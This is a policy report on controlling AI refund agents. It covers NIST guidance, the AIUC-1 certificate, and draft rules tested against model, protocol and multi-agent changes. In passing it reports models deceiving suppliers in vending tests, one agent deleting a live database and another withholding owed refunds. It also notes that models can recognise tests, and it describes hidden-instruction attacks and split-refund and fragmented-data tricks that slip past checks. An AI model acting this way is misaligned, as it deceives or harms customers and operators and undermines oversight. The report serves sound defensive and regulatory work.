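Permission checks can miss harm done through permitted actions. A fraudster with a convincing photograph of someone else's broken kettle may get a refund that is within every limit. An agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill through thousands of permitted calls, and the OpenID Foundation warns that attackers can cause this deliberately. A cap on total spending would contain that damage. Permission checks also miss harmful words, such as dangerous medical advice.

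Agents that use a person's own log-in are harder to control. Ana might give her assistant her bank password and ask it to pay a bill through the bank's website. The bank sees an ordinary session, so it doesn't know to apply a rule for agents. The FIDO Alliance, which develops log-in standards, is working on credentials that would link an agent to its user. NIST describes this work as being at an early stage and expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one. In the meantime, the bank can limit payments from Ana's account, whether she or the assistant makes them.

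Asking people to approve more of an agent's actions can backfire, because users who get constant requests may start clicking "allow" without thinking. NIST compares this to an attack in which a thief with a stolen password sends log-in prompts to the owner's phone until the owner approves one. Some AI companies are working on "flight plans", which would let a user approve a whole series of actions at once.

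Some operators also cannot fully follow the advice on credentials. In March 2026, most companies that supply AI models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, still required customers to use long-lived keys for direct access, according to the OpenID Foundation. An operator could keep the key away from the agent by routing the agent's requests through a separate gateway. But security teams told the foundation that they often get days rather than months to connect an agent to company systems, and reusing an old key is quicker.

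### Advice from companies that sell the controls

Many of the organisations that recommend this approach also sell it. IBM's *Agentic AI identity management*, a product page, says that older identity systems were not built for agents. 1Password, which sells password and access software, makes a similar case for managing agents' identities and directs readers to NIST's work. Jadhav (2026) reports in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* that Nvidia offers software that controls an agent's identity, authority and access while it runs, with optional monitoring in hardware. The Coalition for Secure AI, which published *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), is an industry group whose founders include IBM and Nvidia.

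Vendors have an interest in selling these products, but NIST, which doesn't sell any, agrees with much of their advice. NIST puts more weight on established standards and suggests that organisations start by comparing their current practices with them. For a small shop, that may mean deleting old keys and narrowing the agent's database access before buying anything. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of losses with and without the products.

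### Whether one layer can be enough

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single layer of control can certify an agent's safety, because the necessary facts become available at different times. In their example, a caregiver sends a robot to check on people in three rooms. Before the robot sets off, one control can check whether its plan follows the caregiver's instructions and the privacy rules. Once the robot's sensors provide data, another can detect that a room is closed for a medical procedure. A third has to keep the robot's speed and distance safe while it moves.

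The refund agent has similar stages. The shop can check the planned steps against its refund policy before the agent looks anything up. After the look-up, the shop can check that the order exists and that nobody has already refunded it. During payment, the payment service can stop a run of refunds that grows too quickly.

A payment service could in principle gather all these facts and check them together. The researchers reply that this would recreate the three stages inside one component, so their claim depends partly on what counts as a layer. They also cite a benchmark on which none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety. The agents did much worse on safe behaviour (30.4%) than on safe content (68.4%). The researchers accept that these results are consistent with their argument but don't prove it.

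They also show how to combine the layers' failure rates. If three layers fail with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, the chance that at least one fails is no more than *a* + *b* + *c*, even if the failures are related. To keep wrongful refunds below 1 in 10,000, the shop could allow each layer to fail in no more than 1 in 30,000 refunds. It would then need about 90,000 trials of each layer without a failure to show that rate with 95% confidence.

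If the shop switched to a new model, it would have to restart the count for any layer that relies on the model's judgement. It could reuse more of its evidence on the payment service, which would still run the same code. The researchers list drift after deployment and systems of several agents among the problems they have not solved.

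## NIST's agent guidance and the AIUC-1 certificate

The shop can already limit refunds at the payment service, but it has no official measure of how much protection is enough. Congress has passed no safety law for AI agents, so American companies rely on voluntary guidance and private certificates. NIST, the US standards agency, is extending its older security guidance to cover agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, has written a standard called AIUC-1 and sells insurance to companies whose agents meet it.

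### What commenters asked NIST for

In January 2026 NIST asked the public which threats agents face, how to defend against them, and what the government should do. More than 930 organisations and individuals had replied by the March deadline, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, counted more than 80 of the comments as substantive.

NIST published its own overview, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), that spring. Commenters widely agreed that agents bring new threats and that security worries are holding back their use. They also agreed that ordinary cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They differed more on how specific NIST's guidance should be.

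TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, asked for "performance-defining guidelines", a phrase that describes outcome-based requirements. It warned that rigid mandates could lock in security methods before anyone knows which work best. Two bankers' associations wanted guidance that was "voluntary and technology-agnostic", with examples that each bank could adapt to its own risks. "Technology-agnostic" only rules out naming a technology, so it still allows quite strict rules, such as the rule that a named employee must approve any refund above €200.

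According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the most common position was that NIST should add material on agents to its existing frameworks rather than build a new one. Amazon and Microsoft argued for this. BSA, which represents software companies, pointed out that fixed rules have trouble controlling agents because agents behave unpredictably and keep switching between tools. That is a good argument against rules that try to predict an agent's steps, but it matters much less for a limit at the payment service, which applies whatever steps came before.

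Other commenters asked for specific engineering measures. The AI company Perplexity, the security firm CrowdStrike and others argued that every agent needs at least one enforcement layer outside the model, built from conventional software that always gives the same answer to the same request. Two research groups cited attacks that adapt to a model's defences and get past them more than 90% of the time. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, wanted agents to run in virtual machines instead of containers, which are a lighter way of separating programs. Researchers at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%. An operator would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to demonstrate the higher figure.

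Cognition's proposal is a design rule, so it would become outdated along with the technology it names. A requirement for an outside enforcement layer should last longer because it specifies where the control sits but not how to build it. The requirement would also need to state what the layer must block, since otherwise a layer that approved every request would comply.

### Aviation rules and leaking houses

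TechNet cited aviation as a model, arguing that its regulators had set outcome-oriented standards instead of "mandating uniform technical designs". The clearest example is Part 23, the US rules for aeroplanes with up to 19 passenger seats, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rewrote effective August 2017. The old rules required a stall warning to start at least five knots above stalling speed, while the new ones require a clear warning with enough margin to prevent an accidental stall.

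A manufacturer must show that its margin is enough by a method the FAA has accepted, and the FAA still has to certify each design. Many of the accepted methods are detailed standards from ASTM International, a private standards body, and the FAA accepted some of these only with its own changes. With a few exceptions, manufacturers may also keep following the old prescriptive rules. Most of the detail is now in documents that are easier to revise than a regulation.

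Aviation supports only part of TechNet's case. The FAA did stop prescribing many designs, but its rules are compulsory, and it examines the evidence before a new type of aeroplane goes on sale. ASTM's committees could also draw on decades of accident investigations, which agent developers do not have. The change was also slow, and the FAA published the new rules a year after the December 2015 deadline set by Congress.

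The FAA has already drawn on the new wording for one unfamiliar technology, the electric air taxi that takes off vertically and then flies on wings. It had been preparing to certify such aircraft under Part 23. In 2022 it decided to treat them as a special class instead, but its criteria for the first one, made by Joby, borrowed heavily from Part 23. Accident figures cannot yet show whether the rewrite made flying safer, because it applies to new designs, and most small aircraft in use were designed under older rules.

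New Zealand tried performance-based rules with much weaker checking. Its 1992 building code required roofs and outside walls to keep out water that could cause damage. Builders could follow an official sample solution, or persuade the local council or a private certifier that another method would work. Many began to use smooth, plaster-like cladding with no gap behind it to drain water, often on houses without eaves. Later in the 1990s, revised standards also allowed them to frame houses in untreated timber, which rots quickly when wet.

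The code prohibited damaging leaks throughout, but in 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a total cost of NZ$11.3 billion. Water can sit behind cladding for years before anyone notices, so certifiers had to predict whether a building would leak. Private certifiers also depended on builders for their income. Some building companies had closed by the time owners discovered the rot. The political scientist Peter May, in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003), traced the failure largely to weak accountability.

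New Zealand kept its performance-based code after the crisis but brought back treated timber, introduced licences for builders and published a far more detailed sample solution for walls. The code's general wording was probably not the only cause of the leaks, because British Columbia had a similar problem with leaking apartment blocks under a more prescriptive code.

Investigators examine every serious air crash, but a successful fraud against a refund agent can stay hidden in the shop's accounts for as long as damp behind the wall of a leaking house. Performance-based guidelines for agents would therefore need someone competent to judge the test method in advance. The FAA does this for aeroplanes, but NIST is not a regulator and cannot require it for agents.

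### Agent overlays for an old catalogue

NIST is mostly following the commenters who wanted it to build on existing frameworks. Its catalogue of security and privacy controls, SP 800-53, dates from 2005. Federal agencies must use it, and many companies choose to. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a set of controls from the catalogue that NIST has adapted to a particular situation. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for five uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents working together.

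In January, NIST (2026) published an outline that shows how an overlay would work. It covers predictive AI, such as software that forecasts when a machine will need repair, and gives 11 sample controls. NIST planned to adapt the explanation of each control and, for one of them, a value that organisations fill in. It did not plan to change the wording of any requirement.

One of these controls, least privilege, requires an organisation to allow users, and "processes acting on behalf of users", only the access they need for their tasks. NIST used that phrase years before language models could operate tools, and it describes the refund agent well. An overlay for agents would mainly have to explain how to decide what access an agent needs when it chooses its own steps.

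NIST's progress has been slow. It first aimed to publish a draft overlay early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In January 2026, it moved the target to April to June of that year. It placed the volume on agents last in the series and planned to finish all the volumes in 2027 if resources allowed. In early December 2026, the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still had only the January outline and no draft on agents.

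The delay does less harm because the agent overlay is not a separate set of rules. A federal agency that deploys an agent today must limit the agent's access, because the least-privilege control applies with or without an overlay. But NIST says companies can adopt as many or as few of its suggestions as they like.

Small companies may find little they can use in NIST's guidance. The January outline is written for organisations that already have a cybersecurity programme and the "moderate" set of nearly 300 controls. ACT, an association of app developers, had warned NIST that guidance written for very large companies could shut small ones out.

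The frameworks also leave a gap between a duty and the moment when software can enforce it. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, reviewed 24 sources and found that NIST's frameworks and the international AI standards define obligations but do not specify where to check an approval limit or how to block an unsafe action. They suggest asking four questions about each requirement:

- Can software observe the action before or as it happens?
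- Is the rule clear enough for software to apply?
- Is there time to intervene without defeating the task?
- Can someone later reconstruct what happened?

The €200 approval rule meets all four criteria. A duty to treat customers fairly is too unclear to pass, so it needs human review. Koch and Wellbrock illustrate their method with a worked example but have not tested whether it reduces failures.

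NIST's guidance is voluntary, but it may become hard to ignore. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use published NIST standards when they judge whether a company was negligent, and government buyers and insurers to include them in their own conditions. They also warn that if NIST chose one company's method of identifying agents, every competitor would have to build around it. Guidance that names a product's architecture can therefore protect that product from competition even as the technology changes.

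### From "AI agents" to "SI agents"

The names in NIST's documents have changed faster than the controls. In June 2025, NIST (2025) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had announced plans to turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though older items on its web page still use CAISI.

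NIST's latest change was to rename its overlay project, three weeks after an executive order of 29 September 2026. The order requires agencies to write "super intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Existing laws keep the old term, according to Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026), so a company may now have to follow guidance on SI to comply with a law on AI.

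NIST has not altered its earlier publications, but some of its document numbers are changing. In November it reissued AI 100-2, its list of attacks on machine learning, as a draft called SP 2400-102, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026). The January overlay outline had called for labeling each control with the relevant attack number from AI 100-2. NIST will have to update those labels or keep the old edition available.

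NIST's definitions have changed less than its names. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defined SI agent systems in almost the same words NIST had used for AI agents in January, as a generative model plus scaffolding software. A contract that copied the January definition would still cover the same software, but one that referred to "AI agents as described in current CAISI guidance" would now refer to a centre and a term that NIST no longer uses.

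The October document also introduces the term "SI control incident" for an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's rules or controls. The Replit agent's deletion of a live database appears to fit. A refund that a fraudster obtained through hidden instructions would not, because the agent would have been following the fraudster's orders.

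Anthropic and Microsoft had told NIST that existing definitions of a security incident did not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The older definition depends partly on someone acting "without lawful authority", but Replit's agent had a working credential. In the October document, a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, while a control incident originates from the AI system, and one event can be both.

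On most other matters, the three agencies rely on documents that predate the change of name. They link their ten voluntary practices to items in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, first published in 2014, and its incident-handling guide, first published in 2004. NIST has since revised both. The agencies expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details, but they kept the familiar stages of preparing for, detecting, responding to and recovering from an incident, which a security team can follow whatever the government calls the software.

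### What an AIUC-1 certificate covers

Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and planned to combine insurance, audits and certification for AI agents. Its standard has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. The controls address problems that ordinary security certificates do not cover, such as hidden instructions and actions the agent had no permission to take.

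A company that wants a certificate chooses an AIUC-approved auditor. The auditor examines the company's policies and collects evidence, while AIUC tests the agent. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter between annual audits. LRQA, an inspection company and AIUC partner, describes thousands of simulated attacks each quarter. If an agent resisted 3,000 independent attacks without a failure, AIUC could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 attacks of that kind would succeed, but it would learn little about kinds of attack the testers had not thought of.

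Quarterly tests suit agents better than an annual audit alone, but the shop could change its model the day after a test and run the new version for almost three months before the next test. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the applicant decides what to submit. The shop could seek a certificate for an agent that answers delivery questions and leave out the one that pays refunds.

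AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, so two companies with AIUC-1 certificates may have met different requirements, depending on when they were audited. AIUC can respond to a new attack much faster than ISO can, but it decides on changes alone, without the ballots that browser makers and certificate issuers hold.

Early customers include the software companies UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs. According to LRQA, ElevenLabs's AIUC-1 certificate enabled it to obtain the first insurance policy for AI voice agents. Established auditors also take part. Schellman was the first that AIUC approved, and BSI offers the audit of policies and operational controls as its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The involvement of these companies is evidence of commercial interest in the certificate, but not of whether certified agents cause less harm.

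### When the insurer sets the exam

AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser cites the security writer Zack Korman's criticism that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. A stricter test might fail customers who would otherwise pay for a certificate and then buy a policy. Auditors also have a reason to be lenient, because the companies they examine choose them and can choose someone else next year. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies they rated and gave many of them inflated ratings.

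AIUC's founders reply that careless certification would lose the company money when certified agents caused damage. This answer is strongest if AIUC pays a large share of the claims itself. A company that arranges policies for other insurers can earn a commission while those insurers bear most of the losses. The incentive to certify carefully is absent when a customer buys the certificate without the insurance, and weak for harms the policy excludes.

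The company makes its wider case in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by one of its employees, with contributors from universities, insurers and AI companies. Insurers usually set prices from records of past claims. Trout and colleagues argue that these records go out of date too quickly for agents, because the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. They want insurers to use test results in place of some of the missing claims data, and to keep testing after selling a policy.

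This would give companies a financial reason to keep their controls current, because an insurer can change its terms at renewal without waiting for legislators. But the insurer would be relying on tests that have weaknesses, including that models can recognise when they are being tested. It would also face many claims at once if a widely used model failed, since three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. Trout and colleagues accept that insurers should for now exclude some losses caused by failures at model suppliers. A shop with a certificate and a policy could therefore be uninsured against a fault in the model its agent runs on.

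They cite Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the dangers of electricity, as evidence that insurers can set useful safety standards. That example also suggests a remedy for AIUC's conflict of interest. Underwriters Laboratories tested products for an industry of competing insurers and did not sell policies itself. AIUC could similarly hand its standard and the approval of auditors to an independent body.

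### A certified agent or a certified organisation

By contrast, ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, is process-based. Its certificate covers how an organisation manages AI.

| | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| What the certificate covers | A particular agent and the controls around it | The organisation's system for managing AI |
| Who writes the standard | AIUC | International committees |
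| Who approves the auditors | AIUC | Independent accreditation bodies |
| Technical tests | AIUC tests the agent every quarter | The organisation decides how to test its systems |
| How often it changes | Every quarter | ISO reviews its standards at least every five years |

If the shop replaced its model, its ISO certificate would still describe how it manages AI, but its last AIUC-1 test would describe an agent it no longer uses. The ISO certificate stays accurate longer partly because it contains less information about any one agent. Zeltser recommends looking for both certificates, because a well-run company can still release a badly protected agent, and a company that ignores warnings can have an agent that passes its tests.

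Zeltser notes that a company can satisfy some of AIUC-1's controls on safety and society with documents alone, so those controls share the usual weakness of process-based requirements.

Neither AIUC nor ISO appears to have published a comparison of losses at similar companies with and without its certificate. Insurers are well placed to produce one because they see both the test results and the claims. Trout and colleagues propose a shared incident database that would combine public reports with insurers' own records. Researchers using it would still have to account for careful companies being more likely to seek a certificate.

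## One requirement written four ways and tested against five changes

A regulator writing a rule for the shop's refund agent would need wording that also works for versions nobody has built yet. The shop and the draft rules tested here are invented, but developers are planning similar agents. *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200*, a post on a developer forum for the shop software Shopify, describes a support agent that would pay refunds of up to about $200 without a person's approval.

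The regulator wants no refund above €200 to go out without a person's approval, and no customer's data to reach another customer.

### The four drafts

| Kind | Text |
|---|---|
| Design rule | "Before the agent pays a refund above €200, or opens the record of any customer except the one who wrote, the tool it calls shall obtain an employee's confirmation by an `elicitation/create` message." |
| Outcome-based | "In any quarter, no more than 1 in 10,000 refunds may exceed €200 without a person's approval, and no more than 1 in 10,000 replies may disclose one customer's data to another." |
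| Data-layer | "The payment service shall reject any refund above €200 without a signed approval from a named employee, whoever requests it. The customer database shall release a record only for a case opened by the customer it concerns." |
| Process-based | "Before each change to the agent, the operator shall assess how it could pay an unapproved refund above €200 or disclose a customer's data, test for both, and have a named manager sign off the results." |

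The design rule and the data-layer draft both rely on an employee's approval, but in different forms. In an example from the Model Context Protocol's maintainers, a tool sends the prompt "Delete 3 files?" and the agent's software sends back a yes or no. A reply like that would not prove to the payment service that a person gave it.

To sign an approval, Jonas, the customer service manager, would see the order, amount and recipient on the payment service's own page. His device would then sign a digest, a short code computed from those details. If the agent later changed the amount, the digest would no longer match and the service would refuse to pay. *Provable Compliance* (2026) describes a scheme like this for an invented company whose agent may pay up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. Each payment uses up a one-time code, and if two people must approve, both must approve the same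 digest. A companion paper, *Provable Authority* (2026), adds that approving one large payment does not raise the agent's limit for the next.

### A new model

*Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic replaced the model running its office shop, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also changed the instructions and tools, so the new models may not account for all of the improvement in the shop's results.

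A new model can also bring new kinds of misconduct. Andon Labs, which built the shop with Anthropic, also tests models by having them run a simulated vending business. Its paper *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers in different ways. For example, Opus 5.5 made up price histories, while GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Opus 5.5 also earned less than the older Opus 5.

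All four drafts still apply after the model changes. The payment service and the tools still make the same checks. The process-based draft requires new tests, which help only if they cover the new model's faults. Under the outcome-based draft, the shop must restart its 150-day count of refunds. Wrongful disclosures are even harder to count, because the shop may hear of one only if a customer complains.

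A shop could have a perfect record under all four drafts while its agent refuses to pay customers what they are owed. In a competitive version of the vending test, Opus 5 paid customers just $8.54 in refunds across six runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

### A revised tool protocol

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) replaced the `elicitation/create` message, so the design rule no longer fits a shop that upgrades. A more detailed rule would have gone out of date even sooner. According to MCP's changelog, the same version removed a completion notice and an identifier for some prompts, both of which were only eight months old.

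The shop could comply by staying on the old version, but it would miss a safety improvement. The new version allows tools to prompt a user only while they are handling a request from the agent, which earlier versions only recommended. The other three drafts do not mention the protocol. The shop has to reconnect its software and, under the process-based draft, test it again.

### An agent that writes code

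Some agents write a short program that calls several tools, instead of requesting one tool at a time. For example, the program might find every order lost in the post this week and refund each customer. Anthropic suggests this method partly because the program can process data without passing all of it through the model. Cloudflare's *Code Mode* argues that models are better at writing code than at calling tools because their training data contains much more real code than tool calls.

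Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, offers software for running these programs. *Codemode*, a page of its beta documentation, says that programs could not use tools that needed a person's approval. By June 2026 Cloudflare had found a way to include such tools, as its *How Code Mode works* explains. The program stops when it reaches a tool that needs approval. Once a person approves, the program restarts from the beginning but uses the recorded results of earlier steps instead of repeating them.

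This approval does not use MCP's message, so the shop could break the design rule even though Jonas had approved the refund. If Jonas refuses, the program ends, but its earlier actions are not automatically undone. A program that paid one customer €150 before asking to pay a second customer €250 would leave the first payment in place.

The process-based draft becomes ambiguous because each new program might count as a "change to the agent". If it does, a manager may have to sign off hundreds of programs a day. If it doesn't, untested programs can pay out money. Cloudflare lets developers save a program for reuse, and a regulator could reasonably require sign-off at that point.

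The data-layer draft still works, because the payment service receives the same kind of request. Cloudflare keeps credentials out of the generated code and by default blocks that code from accessing the internet directly, so the program cannot easily bypass the check. If a program runs twice by mistake, one-time approvals also stop it from paying the same large refund twice.

### A screen and an employee's log-in

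Anthropic gave its shopkeeping agent a web browser to check prices and deliveries but no means of payment, so that it had to ask a person before buying anything. Some insurers have taken more risk by letting agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters, the OpenID Foundation reported.

Suppose the refund agent combines the two and uses the shop's refund page in a browser, logged in as Jonas. It makes no tool calls, so the design rule doesn't apply. The shop's records show Jonas's name on every refund, so nobody can count the ones that lacked a person's approval. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes the same problem for an imaginary shopper whose agent buys a shirt against instructions. The retailer can see only that the order came through the shopper's account.

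The result under a data-layer rule depends on where the shop puts the check. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a gateway that sits between agents and their tools. AWS says the gateway's checks remain reliable "regardless of how the agent is implemented", but they cover only requests that pass through the gateway, which excludes browser sessions. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a sample rule that lets only a user called John pay refunds, and an agent logged in as John would satisfy that rule.

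The payment service receives every refund, including those from the browser. But if Jonas needs only his log-in to sign an approval, an agent logged in as him can approve its own refunds. He would have to sign on a device the agent cannot operate, such as his phone. The data half of the draft is weaker, because the agent could have two customers' cases open and copy text from one into a reply to the other.

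### Several agents and a split refund

Andon Labs also runs real businesses, including a café, with teams of agents. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent in charge of others that handle procurement, customer communications and logistics.

Suppose the shop's lead agent passes a €300 claim for a coffee machine to two payment agents. One refunds €150 for the machine and the other €150 for its accessories. Neither payment exceeds €200, so neither needs approval under the design rule or the data-layer draft, and neither counts as a failure under the outcome-based draft. The process-based draft helps only if someone thought to test for split refunds.

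*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen without fraud or fault. In its example, a company limits its purchasing agent to $100 per purchase and $250 a day. Three $90 purchases in one day are each within the first limit but together exceed the second. Only a running total, like the one stockbrokers keep against a customer's credit limit, would catch this. *SoK* (2026), a review of payments between agents on blockchains, finds the same weakness in limits on single transactions.

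The shop cannot rely on the gateway's rule language to keep this total. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the language leaves out stateful operations, which would let one decision depend on earlier ones. That makes the rules easier to analyse, but another system has to record the first €150.

Data can also leak in pieces. In an example from *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), one agent supplies the number 12, another supplies 34, and a third joins them into the access code 1234. A check that searches each agent's contribution for the complete code finds nothing.

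A second agent is a poor substitute for a person in approving an agent's refunds. Anthropic gave its shopkeeping agent an AI "CEO" to enforce discipline. The CEO agent approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it, and tripled the number of refunds. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses.

### How the drafts compare

Each cell in the table gives three answers, in order: whether the text still applies, whether an outsider can still check compliance, and whether the text still prevents the harm. The answers are judgements about invented rules. "Late" means the count shows the harm only after it has happened.

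| Change | Design rule | Outcome-based | Data-layer | Process-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Yes / Yes / Yes | Yes / Slowly / Late | Yes / Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes / Depends on the tests |
| Revised tool protocol | No / No / No | Yes / Yes / Late | Yes / Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes / Depends on the tests |
| Agent writes code | Partly / Yes / Partly | Yes / Slowly / Late | Yes / Yes / Yes | Unclear / Partly / Depends on the tests |
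| Screen and employee's log-in | No / No / No | Yes / No / No | Yes / Yes / Only with a separate device, and only for refunds | Yes / Partly / Depends on the tests |
| Several agents, split refund | Yes / Yes / No | Yes / Yes / No | Yes / Yes / No | Yes / Yes / Depends on the tests |

The data-layer draft does best, but like the design rule it misses the split refund.

### A combined draft

The regulator could combine the useful parts of all four:

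1. No refund above €200, whether paid at once or in parts, shall go out without a person's approval, and no customer's data shall reach another customer.
2. The payment service shall reject any refund, whoever requests it, that would take a customer's total for the past 30 days above €200, unless a named employee has approved that exact payment. The employee shall first see the customer's original message and the order, and shall approve on a device the agent cannot operate. Each approval shall work once. The customer database shall release a record only for a case opened by the customer it concerns.
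3. The operator shall test for breaches of clause 1 before it changes the model, framework, instructions or tool protocol, gives the agent a new tool, account or way of working, adds another agent, or alters the checks in clause 2. It shall also test within a week of learning of a breach or of a supplier's change to the model. The tests shall include split refunds and genuine claims that the agent ought to pay.
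4. Annex A, dated 1 January 2027, lists message formats and test methods that satisfy clauses 2 and 3. The payments regulator's chief engineer shall revise it at least every six months, and an entry shall lapse after a year unless renewed. Operators may use other methods if they show that these work as well.

The 30-day total in clause 2 is a proxy for the aim in clause 1. A fraudster could take €150 and wait 31 days before asking for the rest. The payment service would pay the second refund, but that refund would breach clause 1, so a tester should look for this trick.

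Clause 2 specifies what Jonas must see because people often approve requests they should refuse. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's requests, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who saw the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps approved 32.5%, and those who saw a summary of the consequences linked to those steps approved 24.2%. The difference between the log and the summary could be due to chance. The summary group also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests than the ordinary-prompt group.

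Jonas needs the original message because a summary can leave out the fact that matters. Kurady and colleagues describe a chain of summaries in which an insurance loss "under investigation" becomes simply a loss. Similarly, an agent's summary might report a broken kettle but omit that the customer admitted dropping it.

Clause 3 includes changes to the checks as a trigger because their effects are easy to misjudge. In one of AWS's examples, an extra condition seems to tighten a rule on discounts but loosens it, allowing a previously blocked order for 73 limited-edition items. AWS offers software that detects such effects. In AWS's sample refund rule, the stated limit is "$500 or less", but the code rejects a refund of exactly $500. A single test at the limit would reveal this mismatch.

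The `elicitation/create` message belongs in Annex A, if anywhere. MCP's maintainers finalized the content of the July 2026 version on 21 May, ten weeks before publication, so the chief engineer would have had time to prepare a new entry.

### What the combined draft costs and misses

A customer who returns two €120 jackets in a month would now have to wait for Jonas to approve the refund. If 20 refunds a day needed approval, and each took him 33 seconds, as long as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers typically spent with the summary, he would need about 11 minutes a day. A much larger shop would need several people to approve refunds.

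A fraudster with two accounts could still collect €200 from each. Kurady and colleagues point out that complete records do not help if the system adds up payments for the wrong person. The payment service could also total refunds by the card or bank account that receives them, but a determined fraudster can open more accounts.

The protection for customer data has a larger gap. The database may correctly release Ana's address for her own case, but the agent could keep it in memory and put it in another customer's e-mail a week later. Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that tracks which data an agent used to make each file. It detected 89.2% of 120 attempted violations, and when it could block actions, it cut unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. Annex A could list such a monitor as an accepted method, but the chief engineer would probably have to revise that entry more often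 than the ones on payments.
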